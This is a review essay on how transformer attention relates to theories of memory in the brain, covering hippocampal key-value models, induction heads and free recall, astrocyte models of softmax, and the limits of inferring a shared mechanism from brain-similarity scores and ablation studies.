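The proposals about attention start from an old model of memory. Suppose the brain stores each experience $n$ as a key $k_n$, which helps to find it, and a value $v_n$, which holds its content. A simple biological rule strengthens the connection between two neurons when they are active together. Applied to keys and values, it adds up a table of connection strengths $M$, and a query $q$ then retrieves a mixture of the stored values:

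$$M=\sum_n k_n^{T}v_n,\qquad qM=\sum_n (q\cdot k_n)\,v_n$$

The second formula is the linear attention that can carry out a step of gradient descent. If the key (1, 0) is paired with the value 2 and the key (0, 1) with the value 7, the query (1, 0) returns 2. A slightly wrong query, (0.9, 0.1), returns 2.5 because the other memory interferes. Multiplying the match scores by 10 and applying a softmax gives the first memory over 99.9% of the weight, so the same query returns 2.00 to two decimal places.

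Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, propose that the hippocampus stores the keys used to find memories, while the neocortex stores the values, which are the content of those memories. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that is essential for remembering events, and the neocortex is the brain's folded outer layer. The division makes sense because keys should be easy to tell apart, even for similar events, whereas values should preserve the content.

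They draw on several lines of evidence:

- When someone remembers an event, cortical activity from the original experience returns, and this depends on the hippocampus.
- Rats that received a shock in one box froze only in that box a day later, but a week later they also froze in a different one. A brief return to the first box made the fear specific again, except in rats with hippocampal damage.
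- In birds that hide food, the hippocampus had a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 hiding places, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food.
- People can often say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it. A query might match a key before the value arrives.

These findings support a separation between finding a memory and storing its content, but an older theory of the hippocampus as an index to the cortex explains most of them equally well. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that this theory largely anticipated theirs. The link with transformers adds precise mathematics and raises the harder question of how the brain would learn good keys. Transformers learn them by backpropagation. Gershman and colleagues review alternatives, including a local rule in which each new memory takes over the storage unit that has gone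 unused for longest, and fixed, random keys, which in some models work better than learned ones.

### A transformer that learns to navigate

In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) found a connection between transformers and an existing model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. The task was to predict what comes next on a walk. Someone who sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west should expect the cat again, even if they have never taken that last step before.

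They changed a standard transformer in two main ways. Keys and queries contained only information about position, while values contained only what was seen there. The position codes were also not fixed in advance. The network updated its code $e_t$ after each movement $a$ with a learned matrix $W_a$:

$$e_{t+1}=\sigma(e_tW_a)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. After training in many environments, some position units resembled grid cells, which in real animals become active at regularly spaced points across a room. The units that computed the softmax resembled place cells, which become active in one location.

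Whittington and colleagues show that recalling a memory in the earlier hippocampal model is mathematically almost the same as attention without the softmax. They base their argument on this rather than on the resemblance between activity patterns, which would be weaker support. But the result connects two models, so the evidence that the brain works this way is only as good as the evidence for the hippocampal model. The place-like units also rearranged themselves at random in each new environment. Real place cells don't do so entirely at random, so the researchers had to propose a further group of cells to explain the difference.

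A more basic limit is that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so the hippocampus can't be where the brain does most of what a language model does. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the cortex may have its own short-term version of the same mechanism. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also compares transformers to the hippocampus in function, because both retrieve context from partial cues, but it rejects an anatomical comparison.

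### Induction heads and free recall

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before. If the list was "light, cat, table, water", someone who has just said "cat" is most likely to say "table" next.

A well-known explanation is the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model. In this model, people associate each word with a mental context $t_i$ that changes gradually:

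$$t_i=\rho\,t_{i-1}+\beta\,t_i^{\text{in}}$$

where $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the context that the current word brings to mind, $\beta$ controls how strongly it changes the running context, and $\rho$ keeps the vector at a constant length. Recalling "cat" partly restores its context, which then serves as a cue for the words that followed. With $\beta=1$ the old context disappears at every word and the model recites the list in order. Smaller values let it skip words, as people do.

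*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human episodic memory has almost the same structure as a pair of attention heads that form a variant of the usual induction circuit. The first head finds where the current word appeared before and passes on that position, and the second uses it to find the word that followed.

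Ji-An and colleagues then gave 12 language models a sequence of random tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to tokens at different distances from the current token's earlier copy. They fitted CMR to these attention scores, not to words the models recalled. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of free parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ fell in a similar range to those from existing studies of people. They did not run a new experiment with people or record brain activity.

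Some of the resemblance follows from how researchers define induction heads. A head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token necessarily favours what came next over what came before. The spread of attention to other nearby tokens is more informative, since copying the sequence doesn't require it.

In most of the models, disabling the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR also reduced in-context learning on ordinary web text more than disabling random heads did. This shows that the heads matter but, as Ji-An and colleagues point out, not that they matter because their pattern of attention is human-like.

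### Which cells could compute a softmax?

A softmax is awkward for neurons to compute because it divides each exponentiated match score by the total for all the stored keys. In the sentence about Mary and the cup, the scores 3, 1 and 0 become 20.1, 2.7 and 1 when exponentiated, which add up to 23.8. To give "cup" its 84% share, a circuit has to supply that total to every connection involved.

Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, assign this job to astrocytes, brain cells that wrap around the connections between neurons. A single human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million connections. In their model, connections between neurons store the keys and values as each token arrives, while connections from neurons to the astrocyte accumulate a sum of the keys. When a query arrives, the astrocyte uses this sum to scale all the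 connections by the same amount. The output is

$$\frac{\sum_i \left(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(q)\right)v_i}{\sum_j \phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q)}$$

where $\phi$ is the response of a layer of neurons, chosen so that $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q)$ is close to $e^{k\cdot q}$. The neurons compute the top line and the astrocyte the bottom one, and the result approximates softmax attention.

Astrocytes respond to nearby neurons and can strengthen or weaken the connections between them, but the case that astrocytes perform attention rests on a mathematical construction and simulations. Timing is a particular concern because astrocytes signal through slow changes in calcium. Krotov told MIT News that this slowness is an advantage because it lets them hold information over time. But the total in the formula also depends on the query, so the astrocyte has to produce a new one for every word, and listeners hear about three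 words a second. A later theory, described in IBM's *Why AI may need to think more like the brain’s other half*, gives astrocytes a broader role in storing and retrieving memories.

*Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) assigns the same calculation to different cells. In its model, each area of the cortex acts as one attention head, and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, handles input and output.

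| Step | Neurons and astrocytes | Cortex and thalamus |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving tokens | Input neurons | Thalamus |
| Dividing by the total | Astrocytes | Interneurons in the cortex's upper layers |
| Weighting the values | Connections from hidden to output neurons | Neurons in a deeper layer of the cortex |
| Producing the output | Output neurons | Higher-order thalamus |

Two very different circuit designs can both produce attention-like recall, which weakens the case for either, as with the hand-built regression procedures. Kozachkov and colleagues also derive a version without astrocytes, and say that experiments will have to decide. Interfering with astrocyte calcium should disrupt recall in the proposal that relies on astrocytes and leave it largely intact in the other.

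### Differences that these theories have to explain

Training is one of the main differences between transformers and brains. Transformers are trained with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing the error backwards through every layer. Hattori and colleagues call this nonbiological. Dopamine broadcasts a general signal that is much less specific, and researchers disagree about whether the brain approximates backpropagation in some way. The objection that backpropagation is nonbiological matters most for theories of how a circuit develops, because two circuits can work alike even if different processes produced them.

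The difference in how much language transformers and children receive is harder to dispute. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear about 73 million in ten years, well under a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Whether a transformer needs that much to become brain-like is still disputed, because the evidence from Hosseini and others that a child-sized amount is enough relied on shuffled train-test splits.

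A transformer keeps a separate key and value for every token in its input, often many thousands of them. People recall a smaller share of a list as it grows from 5 to 20 words. Gershman and colleagues argue that the memories are still there but people fail to retrieve them. In one experiment they cite, people became less likely over time to remember where a word had appeared, but those who did remember were as precise as before. This is good evidence for lasting storage, but it doesn't make human memory much more like a transformer's, because a transformer can usually avoid the interference that makes retrieval fail.

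A language model's weights stay fixed while people's synapses keep changing, but it is unclear how much this difference matters. In the astrocyte model, connections between neurons change with every token, so they correspond to the transformer's temporary keys and values rather than to its trained weights. The mouse experiments suggest that some fast learning can happen without one important kind of synaptic change, though short-lived changes may still contribute.

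Transformers lack the brain's recurrent loops, although having many layers and reading back their own output may partly make up for this. Whittington and colleagues had to add recurrent position codes to get grid-like units, and the context in CMR likewise depends on its own previous state. Ji-An and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that deep transformers might build up a similar running context as they process text. If transformers don't, induction heads and human memory produce similar recall patterns by different steps.

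## Whether similarity shows a shared mechanism: the argument and the causal tests

Much of the work that compares models with brains relies, openly or not, on this argument:

1. If a model shared a mechanism with the brain, its activity would predict brain activity.
2. This model's activity predicts brain activity.
3. Therefore, the model shares a mechanism with the brain.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If it rained last night, the street is wet this morning, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a cleaning truck may have come by. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Premise 1 is believable, but the argument would be valid only if premise 1 were reversed. Guest and Martin argue that neuroscientists risk making this mistake when they treat a correlation as an explanation. Guest and Martin find the same reasoning in comparisons between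 monkey and human brains, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

### A match as evidence rather than proof

Most scientists would say that a good match makes a shared mechanism more likely, not certain. How much more likely follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{not shared}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{not shared})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{not shared})}$$

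Suppose someone gives a shared mechanism a probability of 20% before seeing any data, and thinks that a model with the brain's mechanism would match brain activity 95% of the time. If models with other mechanisms would match 5% of the time, a match raises the probability to 83%. If they would match 80% of the time, it rises only to 23%. How strongly a brain score supports a shared mechanism therefore depends mostly on how often models with other mechanisms would get a similar score.

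Whether similarity shows a shared mechanism also depends on what counts as the mechanism. Guest and Martin point out that a deep network computes a non-linear transformation of its input and that the brain must do so too, but this description is too general to explain anything the brain does. Requiring an exact copy would be equally unhelpful, since nobody expects each unit in a network to correspond to one neuron. In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed a standard between these extremes. As *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes it, a model can explain a brain system without having an identical internal structure, because scientific models leave out detail.

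### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Nobody knows the brain's true mechanism, so researchers can't check whether the model with the best score is the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, got round this by generating data from models they knew. They started with 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human choices about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Their procedure had four steps:

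1. Fit each network to the human choices by learning a matrix that reweights and mixes its features.
2. Pick one fitted network and generate artificial choices from it, with as much random variation as people show.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that generated the choices predicts new ones best.

In the simulations, the procedure identified the right network less than 20% of the time with a few thousand artificial choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

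The errors were systematic. One network, a version of CLIP, often best predicted choices that another network had generated. For four of the 20 networks, an average of more than one rival predicted the network's choices better than the network itself did. The results did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every network 500 features, so differences in the number of features weren't the cause. In a larger set of 30 networks, the procedure correctly distinguished convolutional networks, an older design for images, from transformers only 70.3% of the time. If the same is true of brain data, a high score is weak evidence that the brain does anything like attention.

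The flexible fitting seems to be responsible. Two networks may organise pictures quite differently, but if both contain information about, say, whether an object is alive, the learned matrix can emphasise that information in each of them. Networks whose features the fitting had changed most were among the hardest to identify. Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but predicted human choices less well, so a researcher who simply looks for the highest score will tend to choose the method that is worst at telling models apart. (Demircan and colleagues' meta-learning results are less vulnerable, because they didn't fit their networks to human choices.)

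The study covers choices, not brain recordings, which contain much more information per picture but also complicated noise. Avitan and Golan say they can't tell from their results how serious the problem is for neural data. But real comparisons are harder than the study's in one respect, because the true model is never among the candidates.

### Different features, same similarities

Representational similarity analysis, which James Fodor and colleagues used for sentences with swapped roles, normally avoids this kind of flexible fitting. But *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two systems can treat the same pairs of items as similar while responding to entirely different features.

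One system might register only how shiny an object is, and another only its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are shiny and round, while dogs are neither, so both systems will treat balloons and bulbs as similar and dogs as different. Their patterns of similarity will match even though they register different features.

Dujmović and colleagues tested this with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. They added a small patch to each picture the monkeys had seen, in a location that indicated the picture's category. They chose the locations so that categories with similar activity in the monkeys' brains had patches close together. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them using only the patch, and its accuracy fell to around chance when the patch was missing. Yet with the patches present, it matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as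 a normally trained network did. The match was much weaker when the patch locations were unrelated to the monkey data.

This shows that a high score is possible without shared features, but the researchers had used the brain data to design the confound, and ordinary photographs aren't designed that way. They argue that similar confounds can also arise naturally, because categories in real picture sets form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three. Systems that rely on different features can therefore produce much the same broad groupings.

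In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes how language models trained only on written text predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. The models' activity reflects word length, and words with more letters tend to have more sounds. When her team removed the information about word length from a model, it could no longer predict the auditory activity. She adds that they recognised this coincidence only because neuroscientists already understand the region fairly well. In less familiar regions, researchers could easily mistake a similar coincidence for a discovery.

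### If hard tasks leave few solutions

The best reply to these objections is that a shared task can force a shared mechanism. Cao and Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find, and so the more alike any two solutions must be. They call this the contravariance principle. Adding two numbers is easy and can be done in many ways, so two calculators can work differently. If the principle holds for language, the shared-task and shared-mechanism explanations no longer compete, because sharing the task leads to sharing the mechanism.

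In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others put forward a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They observed that as AI models improve, their representations become more alike, even between models of text and models of images. They propose that all such models are converging on the same statistical picture of the world, partly because each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world. If they are right, brains might be converging on that picture too.

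Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, formalise the contravariance principle as theorems. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units correspond one to one. An encoding model tests only for something like weak alignment. Their central result is that on hard tasks, weak alignment in two successive layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one.

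A small example shows why. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one network's two units have weighted sums $x$ and $y$, and the other's have $x+y$ and $x-y$. The networks are weakly aligned before ReLU, because weighted sums of either pair give the other. ReLU breaks this alignment. One unit in the first network outputs zero until $x$ becomes positive and then rises, so its graph bends along the line $x=0$. The second network's outputs bend only along $x+y=0$ and $x-y=0$, and no weighted sum of them bends along $x=0$. Two networks that remain weakly aligned after ReLU must therefore have had matching units before it.

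For a whole layer, the guarantee is

$$\text{share of units that match}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of non-linear units with which a network of that design could solve the task. If the layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 900, at least 90% of them must match. If the task needs only 100, the guarantee drops to 10%. Further theorems show that weak alignment in the last layer spreads backwards through the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

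The mathematics improves on the informal principle, but it's doubtful that language models and brains meet its conditions. The theorems cover stacks of simple layers, which lack a transformer's attention and a brain's recurrent loops. They also require both networks to have few spare units, but when a language model loses an attention head, other heads can often compensate. Finally, both systems must solve the same task. A language model predicts tokens, which it can do better than people, while a person uses language to understand others and decide what to do.

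The brain evidence that Yamins and Nayebi want to explain is also weaker for language than for vision. Position and other simple features account for most of the result in the 2021 study they cite, by Schrimpf and others. Yamins and Nayebi are right that a linear match between two complicated systems would be extremely unlikely if one of them computed random functions, but the more realistic alternative is a system that processes the same input in a different way, like the network that used only patches.

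Researchers could test the principle using artificial networks alone. They could train networks of different designs on increasingly hard tasks and check whether independent solutions become more alike as the tasks get harder and the networks get smaller. They should also intervene on the networks, for example by disabling corresponding parts and checking whether the same errors result. Another test is to search for stimuli on which the networks disagree, a technique that Avitan and Golan recommend for telling models apart. If a hard task leaves only one kind of solution, equally capable networks should rarely disagree, even on unusual stimuli. A set of small networks that all solve a hard task well, but by clearly different steps, would be strong evidence against the principle.

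### Removing the heads that resemble brain activity

A more direct test is to find the parts of a model that resemble brain activity and remove them. If the resemblance reflects shared computation, the model should depend on those parts to do the task people were doing when their brain activity was recorded. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran this test.

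The brain data came from an earlier experiment for which the team had recruited 25 adults. Participants saw seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth (here B) from four options. An eye tracker followed their gaze while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers averaged the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head over the 0.6 seconds after each time a participant's eyes settled on an icon. They then calculated how much the average signal differed between each pair of the eight patterns, which gave an 8×8 table with 28 distinct values.

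They then gave a text version to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights, after three solved examples. In words, the pattern above might be "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", with "risk" as the answer. Every attention head received three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the human table and a table of how much the head's own output differs between patterns.
- The patching score estimates how much the head's output from intact prompts raises the probability of the right answer in a scrambled prompt. The heads with the highest scores are the function vector heads.
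- The concept score measures how consistently the head represents a pattern across English words, German words, symbols and two answer formats.

A head's brain score was almost unrelated to its effect on the answer. The rank correlation between the brain and patching scores averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. The brain and concept scores correlated slightly more, averaging 0.10, but the correlation ranged from −0.20 in one model to 0.33 in another.

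The researchers also removed heads in order of each score, highest first, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of heads at random. The table gives the largest extra drop from removing heads by score, averaged over the 17 models.

| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
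| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The brain-like heads did contribute something, since removing the most brain-like ones did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. But the damage stayed below a third of that caused by removing function vector heads, even after nearly twice as many removals.

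Two kinds of attention head were common among the most brain-like ones. "Repetition heads" attend to items that recur, such as the As in AAABAAA, and "novelty heads" attend to the item that appears only once. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads usually lowered it less than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads, about a sixth of all the model's heads, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

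Yet in all 17 models, the novelty heads tended to attend more to the icons that people looked at longer, with an average correlation of 0.37. In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears only once is also the answer, so we can't tell whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they needed it for the answer. Either way, a model can attend to the same icons as a person without making much use of them.

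### How far the result reaches

The contrast between brain-like heads and function vector heads is overstated because Pinier and colleagues chose the function vector heads by their estimated effect on the right answer, which nearly guarantees a large loss without them. Random heads are a fairer comparison, and the brain-like heads had a modest but fairly consistent effect relative to them. That effect could come partly from where the brain-like heads sit in the network, because the random heads weren't matched by layer.

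The true link between brain likeness and causal effect may also be stronger than the measured 0.017, because random error in the brain scores would pull the correlation towards zero. Each score depends on 28 overlapping comparisons with a single group average, to which some participants contributed more data than others.

The EEG signal may not capture the part of human thinking that solves the puzzle, either. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect visual inspection, attention or difficulty as well as reasoning, and that other electrodes or fMRI might pick out different heads. They also tested removing the most brain-like heads on only one task, with eight patterns. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed novelty heads on eight tasks, including prose and retrieval, and on seven of them this did less harm than random removal typically did. Their experiment is a strong counterexample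 to the assumption that brain-like parts must be important, but it can't show how often that assumption fails.

### Training a model away from brain activity

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained whole models to become worse at predicting brain activity, rather than removing parts of them. The models were BERT, a small GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights, and the brain data were fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

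Merlin and Toneva kept training each model to predict words in the text that the people had read, while an added layer learned to predict the brain images from the model's activity. Ordinary training would also adjust the model's weights to help this layer. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of those adjustments, so the model gradually lost whatever information the layer was using. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, which exposed it to any general damage from the procedure but gave it no real link between text and brain activity to unlearn.

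They compared the two models only where the first had become significantly worse at predicting brain activity but was still about as good at predicting words. The comparison used more than 200 language datasets. For each one, a simple classifier used a model's activity to determine, for example, whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical.

The models trained away from brain activity did worse overall, and significantly so for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent. The averaged differences for syntax, meaning and three other areas, examined separately, were all in the same direction, but none was significant.

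Models trained in the other direction learned to predict brain activity better than before, and they beat the control in every setting. In some settings, however, the original model did better than they did, without any exposure to brain data.

Merlin and Toneva suggest that a match with the brain is necessary for language ability. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that much of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tests. We would expect this if brain activity during reading depends on the grammar and meaning of the text. To stop predicting brain activity, a model has to discard some information about grammar and meaning, and classifiers that need this information then do worse. This would happen even if the model and the brain represented that information for quite different purposes. The classifiers also don't show whether the model itself uses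 the information they recover from its activity.

### Language units and sentences chosen by a model

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a localiser, which compares the brain's responses to sentences and to nonsense words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi and others applied the same comparison to a language model to find the units that respond much more strongly to sentences. These units mattered more for the model's performance on language tasks than randomly chosen units did, and they also matched brain activity better.

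That is a closer link between brain likeness and importance than the one Pinier and colleagues found, but the units were selected differently. The localiser selects units by their response to language and uses no brain recordings. Units that respond strongly to sentences are likely to carry information about them, which would make the units both useful to the model and good predictors of brain regions that respond to sentences. Usefulness and brain likeness can then occur together without either causing the other.

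Greta Tuckute and others (2024) intervened on the brain's input instead. They recorded people's fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences and fitted a GPT-based encoding model to predict them. They used the model to find new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language regions. When other people read these sentences, their responses were strong or weak as predicted.

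This is a much harder test than predicting held-out data from the same experiment, because the encoding model had to predict extreme responses in new people. The result is also causal, since changing the sentence changed the brain's response. The encoding model can therefore predict how sentences affect the brain, but this doesn't show that GPT and the brain process them by the same steps. The response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and a language model can estimate both from the statistics of text, however the brain produces its response.

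### Why all four results can be true

The four experiments seem to conflict only if "brain-like parts matter" is a single claim. They changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | Removed heads that resembled one EEG signal | Accuracy on the same pattern puzzle |
| Merlin and Toneva | Trained whole models to lose information that predicts fMRI | What classifiers could recover about language |
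| AlKhamissi and others | Disabled units that respond to sentences | Performance on language tasks |
| Tuckute and others | Chose the sentences people read | Strength of the brain's response |

Suppose a model represents the grammatical role of each word in many heads, and the brain's language regions also respond to grammatical roles. Disabling some of the heads whose activity most resembles the brain's would do limited harm, because other heads carry the same information. Training the whole model until nothing in its final layer predicts brain activity would remove the information from that layer, so the model would do worse on tests of grammar. Disabling the units that respond most to sentences would probably also do a lot of damage, since much of the model's language processing depends on them. Sentences with a strange structure would produce unusual activity in both the model and the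 brain, so the model could help researchers find such sentences.

Pinier and colleagues found a small example of such redundancy. Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B reduced its accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads every time. They, too, say their findings need not conflict with those of Merlin and Toneva or AlKhamissi and others.

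None of these experiments disabled corresponding parts in both systems. To run such a test, researchers would have to pair a group of attention heads with a brain region, disrupt the heads by ablation and the region by magnetic stimulation through the skull, and compare the errors item by item. If the two parts do the same job, the errors should agree even on items not used to choose the pair, and disrupting a different brain region should produce different errors.
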